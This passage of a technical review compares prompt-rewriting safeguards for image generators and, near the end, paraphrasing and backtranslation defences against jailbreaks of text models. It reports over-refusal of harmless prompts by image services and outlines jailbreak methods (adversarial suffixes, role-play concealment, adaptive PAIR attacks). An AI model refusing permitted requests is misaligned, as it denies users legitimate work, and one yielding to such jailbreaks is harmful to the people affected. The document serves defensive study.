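According to the guards, GPT-5.4 made more than half of the prompts safe, but on average more than a third of the images were still unsafe. This is a poor result for a recent model, probably because of the instruction it was given. Li and colleagues adapted that instruction from a prompt-enhancement template for the generator FLUX.2, which included an instruction to preserve the visual content. GPT-5.4 may have left harmful details in place to comply. The test fairly closely resembles a service that adds a language model to improve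 its pictures and hopes this will also make them safer, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-5.4 would do if told to put safety first.

Cleaner prompts did not reliably lead to safer images. The share of prompts still unsafe after rewriting varied by 46 percentage points between collections, while the share of unsafe images varied by only about 10. For the Lexica-4chan prompts, the generators produced unsafe images more often than the guards flagged the rewrites. Even if every flagged rewrite led to an unsafe image, about 10% of the images from unflagged rewrites would still have to be unsafe, well above the 3% for clean prompts in the invented example.

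Detector errors could account for some of this. Two people labelled 560 images, and the detectors agreed with one of them 81.6% of the time and with the other 79.1%. The two people agreed with each other only 78.6% of the time, so the detectors did about as well as could be expected, but many individual verdicts are debatable. The comparison also doesn't include images generated from the original prompts, so it can't show how much rewriting lowered the rate of unsafe images.

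Li and colleagues also found that rewriting protects less well when the system has to preserve part of the user's wording exactly.

### Whether rewriting makes prompts more explicit

Prompt enhancers add detail, and some of that detail could be harmful. *SSP* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem, compared its own method of enhancing prompts with three others. Two were MagicPrompt and BeautifulPrompt, language models trained to write prompts for attractive pictures, and the third was ChatGPT, acting as a prompt engineer. The researchers scored the enhanced prompts with Detoxify, which rates text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, threats, insults and similar qualities, and recorded how often GPT-4 declined to make an image.

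| Prompts | Average Detoxify score | Rejected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00049 | 5.84% |
| ChatGPT | 0.00045 | 3.74% |
| MagicPrompt | 0.00060 | 21.31% |
| BeautifulPrompt | 0.00061 | 17.92% |
| SSP | 0.00040 | 1.20% |

The two specialised enhancers raised both figures and ChatGPT lowered them, but the changes in toxicity are tiny. All the scores are close to zero because the original prompts were ordinary descriptions, many derived from captions of everyday photographs. The experiment therefore does not test what an enhancer does with a harmful request.

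The rejection rates differ far more, with MagicPrompt's output rejected more than three times as often as the original prompts. Cheng, Liu and colleagues blame the way such enhancers add words without control, which can change a prompt's meaning and introduce unsafe elements. That is plausible, but GPT-4 could also have rejected prompts for reasons unrelated to toxicity, such as naming an artist or a public figure. They do not break the rejections down by cause.

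SSP uses a small classifier to choose a suitable camera for each subject, then adds a phrase such as "Award winning photography, Canon EOS 5D Mark IV" to the end of the prompt. It deletes nothing from the user's description, yet the toxicity score fell by 18% and GPT-4 rejected only about a fifth as many prompts. A harmless phrase can evidently lower a toxicity score and make a filter more lenient, so an improvement on either measure doesn't prove that a rewriter has removed anything harmful.

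Leng and colleagues found that multimodal models, which combine a chat-style language model and an image generator in one system, produced more unsafe images than Stable Diffusion 3.5. One possible explanation was that the language part adds toxic details to a vague prompt before the image part draws it. To test this, they asked three of the models to rephrase 30 detailed unsafe prompts and scored the rephrased text with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.

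The average score fell from 0.368 for the original prompts to 0.247 with Bagel, 0.210 with Janus and 0.117 with Janus Pro. Leng and colleagues rejected their hypothesis. They attribute at least part of the difference in safety to the multimodal models' understanding, since these models could turn complicated unsafe prompts into coherent pictures, whereas Stable Diffusion often produced damaged ones.

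Janus Pro's results suggest that the toxicity of the text is a poor guide to the safety of the images. Janus Pro lowered the toxicity score the most when asked to rephrase the 30 prompts. But when it generated images directly from the original prompts in a separate test, 61.3% were unsafe, the highest share of any model tested, compared with 28.0% for the larger Stable Diffusion model. Janus Pro may therefore be able to make a prompt less toxic without doing so when it generates images.

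The toxicity scores are also weaker evidence against elaboration than they appear. Toxicity classifiers respond strongly to rude language, and a rewriter can replace swear words with a precise description of the same scene. The score would then fall, but the image would be just as explicit. Refusals would also lower the average score, and Leng and colleagues don't report how many there were in this test. Comparing images generated from the rephrased prompts with images from the originals would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

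The two studies give no good reason to expect a general chat model to make prompts more toxic. The risk seems greater with a model trained only to make pictures more attractive, because that training does not discourage harmful detail. How often such a model makes an already harmful prompt more explicit is still unknown.

### What happens to harmless prompts

A rewriter can score well on harmful prompts by changing everything it receives. To check for this, Lee and colleagues ran four rewriters on 3,000 harmless COCO captions and counted how many they left unchanged.

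| Rewriter | Unchanged captions | Changed captions, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 97.7% | 69 |
| VALOR | 92.4% | 228 |
| IPR | 54.9% | 1,353 |
| POSI | 25.9% | 2,223 |

VALOR's detectors can pass a prompt to the generator before rewriting starts. SPOT generates rewrites of every prompt but keeps the original if the original's estimated risk is low enough. IPR must learn from examples when to output "keep". POSI's training pairs gave it little opportunity to learn that most prompts need no cleaning.

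The SPOT researchers made these measurements themselves, and the captions suit their system well, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. They are also consistent with the CLIP scores on COCO, where POSI and IPR scored furthest below the unprotected generator.

The CLIP scores give a rough estimate of how damaging the changes were, if we assume that an unchanged caption scores the same as it would without a rewriter. POSI lowers the average score by 4.93, or about 6.7 points per changed caption, and IPR lowers it by 3.32, or about 7.4 per changed caption. IPR changes fewer captions than POSI, but its changes seem to be at least as drastic. VALOR lowers the score by only about 1.8 points per changed caption, though this estimate is based on far fewer changed captions.

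Guards that block prompts also interfere with the same captions. Latent Guard and GuardT2I, which work from the generator's encoding of the prompt, blocked 13.5% and 32.9% of them, respectively. POSI interferes with far more captions than either guard, but its users at least receive a picture.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR without its detectors by sending all 412 of their social-norm prompts straight to the language model for rewriting. The false negative rate fell from 11.2% to 0%, but the false positive rate rose from 6.5% to 100%. The system treated all of the roughly 150 harmless prompts as unsafe, compared with about ten when the detectors were in place.

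Zhao and colleagues describe this as over-sanitisation, but the 100% follows almost automatically from the design, because a system that sends every prompt for rewriting flags every prompt, whichever language model it uses. The figure doesn't measure how much the model changed the harmless prompts. Some rewrites may have been nearly identical to the originals, though this is unlikely because VALOR's general instruction is to make the prompt safe, with no mention of returning a harmless one unchanged. An operator who doesn't use a guard should at least instruct the rewriter that it can return harmless prompts unchanged, as Sakurai and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini.

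### Harmless prompts that look harmful

COCO captions are an easy test because few of them contain anything suspicious. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much harder test of 4,600 harmless prompts that image services are likely to refuse, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the prompts and filtered out harmful ones. The team then kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused to illustrate.

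The researchers tested whether rewriting could reduce these unnecessary refusals. Gemini rephrased the sensitive parts of each prompt while keeping its core meaning and key terms, and people then judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. The table shows refusal rates before and after rewriting for the two categories studied.

| | Sexual content | Illegal activities |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3, refusals | 68.0% → 50.5% | 48.0% → 2.0% |
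| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, refusals | 36.5% → 7.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, refusals | 62.0% → 41.9% | 72.5% → 46.0% |
| Rewrites that kept the meaning | 66.2% | 44.0% |

Refusals fell everywhere, but the rewrites lost the original meaning in a third of the sexual-content prompts and more than half of the illegal-activity prompts, where refusals fell more. Some users would therefore have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for instead of a refusal. The original prompts were harmless, so changing their meaning did not improve safety.

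The researchers identified two common kinds of rewrite. One added a safe context, such as an educational or scientific purpose, but kept the sensitive terms, which usually preserved the meaning. The other replaced sensitive terms with neutral ones and often distorted the request, for instance when a vague euphemism replaced "pornography".

The difference between services fits how Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe the services' filters. FLUX1.1 Pro relies on a check of the finished image, so rewording a prompt helps it pass only if the picture changes too. DALL·E 3 also uses a language model to judge the text, and milder wording alone can satisfy that filter. Fewer refusals therefore don't necessarily mean greater safety, because a filter may accept a new description of the same harmful picture.

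Adding a safe context doesn't always help either. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of their harmful counterparts. In one pair, a request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling was refused, while a request for a realistic scene of smugglers marking routes on a map in a warehouse was accepted.

*OVERT* overstates how often rewriting would spoil an ordinary request, because the team chose prompts that tend to provoke refusals. The COCO captions understate it, because few of them would provoke a refusal. A medical illustrator, a crime novelist or a war historian would send many prompts like those in *OVERT*, so a rewriter that leaves 97.7% of everyday captions unchanged might still alter many of their requests.

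## How results change when the rewriter or the generator is replaced

The operator of an image service chooses the language model and the generator separately and can replace either later. Researchers can learn how much each contributes to safety by changing one and keeping everything else the same. The SPOT and VALOR papers, which describe systems that rewrite prompts by instruction, both report experiments of this kind.

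### Language models of different sizes in SPOT

Lee and colleagues ran SPOT with language models from two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama (1 to 70 billion). They kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator and left the image check and all settings unchanged. The table gives the unsafe rates for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Language model | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
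|---|---|---|---|
| None (no rewriting) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Larger models did better on all three prompt sets, but most of the improvement occurred by the time models reached 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 32B and 72B Qwen models were slight exceptions to this trend on Unsafe Diffusion. That set has only 932 prompts, so a difference of one percentage point is about nine images.

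Even the smallest model prevented most of the unsafe images. On CoProV2, the 0.5B Qwen model lowered the unsafe rate by 39 percentage points, and the 72B model lowered it by 10 points more. The 0.5B model achieved about 80% of the 72B model's reduction on CoProV2 and about 69% on I2P. The choice of model still matters, because the 0.5B model left six times as many unsafe images on CoProV2 as the 72B model did.

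The image check alone can't explain this result, because SPOT returns the last image when every attempt fails, and very few images from unchanged CoProV2 prompts pass the check. A language model that only copied its prompts would therefore leave the unsafe rate close to 0.51. But SPOT's instruction to write cheerful scenes may have made rewriting easy for small models.

Retries also make weak rewriters look better than they are. Suppose one model's rewrites fail to produce an acceptable image 40% of the time and another's 10% of the time. With up to three independent attempts per prompt, the failure rates drop to 6.4% and 0.1%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 6. The main difference is then that the weaker model needs more images per prompt, an average of 1.56 compared with 1.11.

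SPOT uses one model both to propose rewrites and to score them, so the experiment also changed the proposer and the scorer together. A small model could write good candidates but choose badly among them, or recognise a safe prompt but be unable to write one. Testing a small writer with a large scorer, and the reverse, would measure the two abilities separately.

The size comparison doesn't count refusals separately either. SPOT needs each unsafe phrase and its replacement listed in a fixed data format. A refusal, or a badly formatted answer from a very small model, would probably give SPOT no edits and leave the user's prompt as the only candidate. Some of the 0.5B model's failures may therefore have been formatting errors rather than poor judgments about safety.

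Small differences between the larger models deserve little weight. With SPOT's usual 7B model, changing only the sentence encoder lowered the unsafe rate on CoProV2 from 0.04 to 0.02, the same rate as the 72B model with the original encoder. The Llama models also differ in more than size, because the two smaller ones are from version 3.2 and the two larger ones are from version 3.

A larger model doesn't always lower the unsafe rate, as the 3B and 7B versions of IPR showed. SPOT's instruction sets a single extreme standard, so a more capable model mostly gets better at meeting it, whereas a more capable IPR model can also get better at leaving prompts unchanged.

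### The same rewriters with other Stable Diffusion models

Lee and colleagues also kept the rewriting systems fixed and changed the generator, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, a larger model in the same series. Each cell below gives the unsafe rates on CoProV2, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, in that order.

| System | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
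| No protection | 0.51 / 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.31 / 0.47 |
| IPR | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.07 / 0.06 |
| SPOT | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.02 |

Changing the generator moved SPOT's unsafe rate by at most two percentage points and IPR's by at most four. Switching from IPR to SPOT on the same generator lowered the rate by one to six points. With these three generators, the choice of rewriting system therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of generator. SPOT left harmless pictures almost unchanged on all three. With SDXL, its CLIP score on COCO captions was 36.01, compared with 36.05 without protection.

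AlignGuard, which trains safety modules and inserts them into the generator's network, performed less consistently across generators. Its unsafe rate on CoProV2 was 0.07 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.12 with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.09 with SDXL.

The test is narrow because the three generators belong to one family and were about equally unsafe to begin with. It shows that SPOT and IPR keep working when an operator upgrades within that family, but not how much a very different generator would affect the results.

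### Four language models with four generators

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on a more varied set of generators, pairing each of four language models with each of four generators. One of these, PixArt-α, is an open generator from outside the Stable Diffusion series. The table shows the percentage of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that were safe. The averages exclude the row without a rewriter.

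| Language model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PixArt-α | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 78.7 | 72.2 | 93.7 | – |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 92.7 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 92.0 | 98.7 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 90.7 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8B | 86.7 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.3 | 91.4 |
| Average | 90.5 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 94.6 |

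Without a rewriter, the safest generator beat the least safe by 25.8 percentage points. Adding a rewriter narrowed this gap to between 6.7 points with Zephyr and 12.6 points with Qwen. On the same generator, the gap between the best and worst rewriters ranged from 3.3 points on PixArt-α to 9.3 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

For the three Stable Diffusion models, adding even the worst rewriter improved safety more than replacing it with the best one. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the Qwen model raised the share of safe images by 18.8 percentage points, and replacing it with DeepSeek added 6.0 more. But PixArt-α produced 93.7% safe images without any rewriter, slightly more than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did with DeepSeek.

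With SDXL, replacing Qwen with DeepSeek cuts the share of unsafe images from 9.3% to 0.7%. The difference is only 8.6 percentage points, but it means about 92% fewer unsafe images, which would matter for a large service.

Across the 16 combinations with a rewriter, a rough analysis of variance attributes about 50% of the variation to the generator and 31% to the language model. The remaining 19% comes from particular pairings and from chance. The analysis compares how widely the averages for each generator and each language model spread around the overall average of 94.6%.

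These shares depend heavily on which models are tested. Without PixArt-α, the result reverses, and the language model accounts for about 64% of the variation and the generator for 27%. An operator choosing among Stable Diffusion models would therefore gain more from a better rewriter, but one willing to consider PixArt-α could gain at least as much by changing the generator.

Part of PixArt-α's advantage may come from following prompts less closely. Without a rewriter, its images had a CLIP score of 24.47 on these prompts, compared with 26.70 to 29.19 for the other three generators. A generator that follows sexual prompts less closely will produce fewer sexual images, but it may also give users who make harmless requests images that don't match what they asked for.

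I2P has 930 sexual prompts, but the percentages with a rewriter fit a sample of only about 150 images for each combination of rewriter and generator (for example, 99.3% is 149 out of 150). With samples of that size, a difference of less than about six points between two combinations could easily be due to chance. On PixArt-α, the best and worst of the four rewriters differ by only five images. The percentages without a rewriter don't fit a sample of 150, so Zhao and colleagues may have measured them on a larger set of prompts.

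Zhao and colleagues overstate their weakest results by writing that every combination scores above 90%, when their table shows 86.7% and 88.7% for Qwen. They counted safe images with Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker, which suits these prompts because it mainly detects sexual content. But if VALOR uses the same checker to decide when to regenerate an image, some of the improvement comes from the second attempt rather than from the rewrite.

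### Judging a prompt and rewriting it

Zhao and colleagues labelled each test prompt in advance as one to allow or one to block. VALOR's accuracy figures measure only whether it flagged the right prompts, not whether the images were safe. If a language model flagged a prompt correctly but rewrote it badly, the miss rate would not count that failure.

VALOR should flag about 102 of the 452 prompts in the intention test. Many of the others use alarming words for a legitimate purpose, such as a health warning, a notice about criminal penalties or a lesson on the Holocaust. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four generators for this test and the social-norm test.

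| Language model | Intention, missed | Intention, false alarms | Social norms, missed | Social norms, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7B | 0–3.9% | 0–2.0% | 5.5–11.0% | 0% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 5.9–8.0% | 0–0.3% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0–2.0% | 0–0.9% | 0–4.4% | 1.6–4.9% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8B | 31.0–33.3% | 0–0.3% | 18.7–19.8% | 0% |

The generator can't influence a decision that VALOR makes before any image exists, so differences across generators measure the noise from repeating the test with the same language model. DeepSeek missed between zero and four of the unsafe prompts in the intention test. Qwen missed 34 in its worst run, far more than noise of this size could explain.

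Zhao and colleagues attribute Qwen's misses to a smaller model's weaker understanding. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B Llama model did at least as well as both 7B models in the intention test. The Llama model is newer than Zephyr, so better training may have made up for its smaller size.

In the social-norm test, Zephyr caught every unsafe prompt but flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek, which has the same number of parameters, flagged no harmless prompts but missed up to 11.0% of the unsafe ones. The difference seems similar to the effect of making a guard more or less cautious by changing its threshold. The percentages fit a test of 91 unsafe and 61 harmless prompts, so Zephyr wrongly flagged about four prompts.

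Llama judged prompts best, with low miss rates in both tests, but DeepSeek and Zephyr led to safer images on I2P's sexual prompts. On average, 97.5% of images were safe with DeepSeek, 95.7% with Zephyr, and 94.0% with Llama. An operator who picks a rewriter by its score as a guard could therefore choose a model that yields fewer safe images.

Qwen's misses also had little effect on image safety in the intention test. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, 94.5% of its images were safe, the same as Zephyr's and just below DeepSeek's 94.9%. One reason is that the 34 prompts Qwen missed are only 7.5% of the test. Another is that a picture made from a request like "Tutorial for creating chemical weapons" contains little for the safety checker to detect. This weakness in the checker probably also explains why at least 84.9% of images in the social-norm test passed with no rewriter, even though most prompts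 in the full set are unsafe.

Qwen, the smallest language model, wasn't the fastest either. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it added about 1.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for DeepSeek and 0.7 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues timed only 20 prompts, but the result is a reason to measure speed rather than assume a smaller model is faster. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, which took about 35 seconds per image, none of the four language models added more than about 2.2 seconds.

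### What makes one generator safer than another

VALOR's table shows large differences between generators but not their cause. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 image generators released over more than four years and found that newer ones tended to produce unsafe images more often. The rate of nudity stayed fairly stable, while the rate of self-harm images rose substantially.

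They suggest two causes. Many developers filter sexual images out of their training data but leave other kinds of harm largely unfiltered. Newer generators also follow prompts better and draw more realistically, so an unsafe request is more likely to produce a recognisably unsafe picture. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX generators in the comparison.

Finished products differ in more than their training data, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. To do that, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on seven datasets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images. They gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 written to elicit unsafe content, then used LlavaGuard to judge the outputs. The table shows the four versions trained on about 8 million images.

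| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts | Unsafe output, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The share of unsafe training images mattered more than their number. Training on 8 million images, 96,000 of them unsafe, led to unsafe output 20.6% of the time. When the same 96,000 were in a dataset of 1 million, the rate was 26.2%.

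The generator trained on the 1.2% dataset produced unsafe content 20.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the generator trained on no flagged images. The unsafe training images therefore account for about four percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues describe the result as a 17-fold amplification because 20.6% is about 17 times 1.2%, but this is misleading because nine tenths of the test prompts ask for unsafe content.

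Repeated training runs support an effect of that size. Five generators trained with 1.2% unsafe images averaged 21.8% unsafe output, compared with 17.7% for five trained with none. But in the published results for both groups, the first row of figures is identical to the first column, although the two should come from different sets of images. This looks like an error, so the estimates of how much chance contributes need checking.

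Replacing the generator's text encoder also had a large effect. With no flagged images in training, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe with the standard encoder, T5-Gemma, and 14.7% with an ordinary CLIP encoder. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to forget unsafe concepts, the rate was 9.6%, about a third lower than with ordinary CLIP. The comparison between these two is the fairest because they share a design. By contrast, tripling the size of the generator changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

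Friedrich and colleagues attribute the unsafe output that remains after filtering largely to the text encoder, but some of it may come from imperfect filtering. They used LlavaGuard to identify unsafe training images, and three other classifiers agreed with it on only 62% to 70% of a shared sample. A dataset that LlavaGuard rates as 0% unsafe could therefore contain many images that another classifier would label unsafe.

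Fine-tuning can also make a generator less safe. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each version on roughly 3,000 attractive images, none of which their classifiers flagged. The unsafe rate rose for every version, and for the one originally trained on no flagged images it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. An operator who replaces a generator with a version fine-tuned to make more attractive images should therefore test its safety again.

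On safe prompts, all seven versions produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier errors. This helps explain why a rewriter narrows the gap between generators. Suppose a rewriter makes 90% of the unsafe prompts as harmless as the safe ones and leaves 10% unchanged. The version trained with 9.6% unsafe images would then produce unsafe output about 3.8% of the time (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 29.2%), and the version trained without any would do so about 2.7% of the time. The gap would fall from 10.9 percentage points to 1.1.

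In this calculation, the fraction of the gap between generators that remains equals the share of prompts left unchanged. VALOR's rewriters narrowed the gap only to 26–49% of its original size. Many of their rewrites probably still contained something suggestive that one generator drew more explicitly than another.

### Safeguards inside the generator

Developers can also add safeguards to the generator without changing its weights. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that does this in three stages. A small classifier first grades the encoded prompt for sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The system then blocks the worst prompts, passes the harmless ones and sends those in between to SAGE, a component that edits the encoding.

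SAGE works on one token at a time. It replaces a token, encodes the prompt again and measures how much of the new encoding lies outside the directions associated with forbidden concepts. For the wounded soldier, the gore concepts include "Blood" and "Corpse". If replacing "blood" moves the prompt unusually far from those concepts, SAGE treats the token as a likely source of the problem. It then blends the token's original encoding with a cleaned version:

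new encoding = (1 − γ) × original + γ × cleaned

The value of γ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the token looks more suspicious, reaching 0.5 at a chosen threshold, so SAGE only partly changes a borderline word. SAGE resembles a rewriter but produces no new text for an engineer to inspect.

A detector then inspects the picture about halfway through generation. These generators start from random noise at time t = 0 and move towards a finished image at t = 1, predicting a direction of movement, v, at every step. The detector looks at an estimate of the finished image:

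estimated image = current image + (1 − t) × v

If the estimate looks unsafe, InGuard stops generating, which saves at least half of the steps. At this stage, the detector's average F1 was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of a similar classifier that checks finished images.

Wang and colleagues compared InGuard with an outer guard. The outer guard uses one classifier for the prompt and another for the finished image, and blocks anything either flags. They tested both systems on 10,000 prompts that a vision-language model wrote from real images. The two columns on harmless prompts show how often each system blocked the request or noticeably changed the picture. The last column shows how often SAGE made a picture safe when a flagged prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe one.

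| Generator | Safe, no guard | Safe, outer guard | Safe, InGuard | Harmless disturbed, outer guard | Harmless disturbed, InGuard | SAGE success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% | 55.9% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% | 67.6% |
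| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 54.1% |

InGuard was at least as safe as the outer guard on every generator and clearly safer on FLUX.2-klein, and it interfered with less than half as many harmless requests. Both systems nearly eliminated the differences in safety between generators. The gap between the safest and least safe fell from 12.5 percentage points without a guard to 1.7 with the outer guard and 0.9 with InGuard.

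These safety rates count a blocked request as safe, so they don't show how many users received a picture. SAGE's success rate is more informative, and it varies greatly with the generator. SAGE made more than two thirds of the unsafe pictures safe on FLUX.2-klein but fewer than a third on HunyuanImage-2.1, where InGuard relies much more on blocking. Two generators with almost the same safety rate can therefore differ greatly in how often users receive a picture.

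The comparison also favours InGuard in several ways. Wang and colleagues built the test set and trained the classifiers on data from the same process. They set InGuard's blocking thresholds separately for each generator but used the same text thresholds for the outer guard throughout. More importantly, InGuard can repair a risky prompt, while the outer guard can only block it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the improvement comes from working inside the generator or from having an alternative to refusal. An outer guard that sent risky prompts to a text rewriter such as SPOT would be a fairer comparison.

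Like other native guards, InGuard is tied to one generator, so an operator who changes the generator has to adapt both of its classifiers to the new generator's encodings and intermediate images.

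## Rewriting prompts for models that answer in text

A language model with safety training usually refuses a harmful request that is worded plainly, and it fails mostly on requests that hide their purpose. A rewriter can therefore improve safety by stating the true request plainly and leaving the model to refuse it if it is harmful, whereas a rewriter for an image generator has to remove the harmful part of the prompt.

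A rewriter that leaves a harmful request unchanged can still succeed when the prompt goes to a text generator, because the generator may refuse it. The same unchanged request counts as a failure with an image generator. Softening the wording without changing the purpose can make an image milder, but it may make a text generator less likely to refuse.

### Paraphrasing the request

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrases the user's prompt, and the generator receives only the paraphrase. The jailbreaks in this test added a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. The paraphrase usually kept the request and dropped the string, so the generator could recognise the request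 as harmful.

The table shows how often three generators complied with harmful requests.

| Generator | Jailbreak, no defence | Jailbreak, paraphrased | Plain request, no jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing the attack prompts reduced how often Vicuna and Guanaco complied to about the rate for harmful requests without an attack. It helped little with Alpaca, which complied with almost every harmful request even without an attack. With the same rewriter and the same kind of attack, the final compliance rate ranged from 5% to 88% depending on which model answered.

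Jain and colleagues attribute Alpaca's small improvement to GPT-3.5 sometimes refusing to paraphrase harmful prompts. The text generator then receives an apology instead of the harmful request, so they count these refusals as a possible second benefit.

Paraphrasing also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

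Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags as suspicious. Their detector, which looks for improbable strings of text, flagged 6–9% of harmless prompts on average, so most harmless prompts would reach the model unchanged. They did not compare paraphrasers. They used Llama 2 7B as the paraphraser only to test whether an attacker with full access to it could defeat the defence, and found that this was possible.

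### Inferring the request from a draft answer

A paraphraser still works from text that the attacker wrote. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, proposed working from the generator's answer instead:

1. The generator drafts an answer to the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. A rewriter receives only the draft and guesses what request it answers. If several requests fit, it gives the most harmful one.
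3. The generator answers the guessed request.
4. If the generator refuses this time, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original draft.

In one example, a long role-play concealed a request for a robbery plan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the plan. Paraphrasing the prompt kept the role-play, and the model complied again. The rewriter inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target" from the draft answer, and GPT-3.5 refused that request.

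The guessed request serves only as a test, so a harmless prompt keeps its original answer unless the generator refuses the guess. A bad guess can cause an unnecessary refusal. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues check how well the guess explains the draft:

l = (1/N) × Σ log P(draft token i | guessed request, earlier draft tokens)

The value l is the average log-probability that the generator gives to the first N tokens of the draft. If l is below −2, the system ignores the guess and returns the draft. With natural logarithms, −2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary prompts with answers rated from 1 to 10, Vicuna-13B scored 6.80 without a defence, 6.11 with unfiltered backtranslation and 6.34 with this filter. The filter did not reduce safety, but it needs the generator's token probabilities, so the researchers applied it only to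 open models.

They tested three generators on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna-13B as the rewriter. The table shows how often each defence stopped PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to keep revising its prompt. In the last two columns, PAIR could test its prompts on the system with the defence in place.

| Generator | No defence | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation | Paraphrasing, adapted attack | Backtranslation, adapted attack |
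|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 80% | 94% | 4% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 78% | 88% | 64% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64% | 90% | 98% | 54% | 94% |

Backtranslation did better in every case. Paraphrasing lost all of its benefit on Vicuna and Llama once the attack could adapt, so testing a defence only against fixed attacks may reveal little. The scoring was also lenient, because GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10 and any rating below 10 counted as a successful defence.

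Wang and colleagues also tried different rewriters with Vicuna as the generator. Against three attacks that were not adapted to the defence, the defence succeeded 92% of the time with GPT-3.5, 94–98% with Llama 2 and 92–98% with Vicuna. These differences are at most three requests out of 50. The paper gives both 96% and 92% for the same attack and combination of models, so gaps of this size mean little. Answer quality ranged only from 6.16 to 6.42.

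The choice of generator mattered much more than the choice of rewriter. With the rewriter fixed, the success rate against the adapted attack ranged from 56% with Vicuna to 94% with Llama 2. This makes sense because the rewriter only has to describe the request, while the generator has to refuse it. Vicuna worked about as well as the other two models as a rewriter, even though its developers did not specifically optimise it for safety.

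Backtranslation roughly doubled the time needed to answer an ordinary prompt on Vicuna, from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds. With this shortcut, the defence stopped 96% of attacks in the timing test instead of 98%.

### When a language model gains vision

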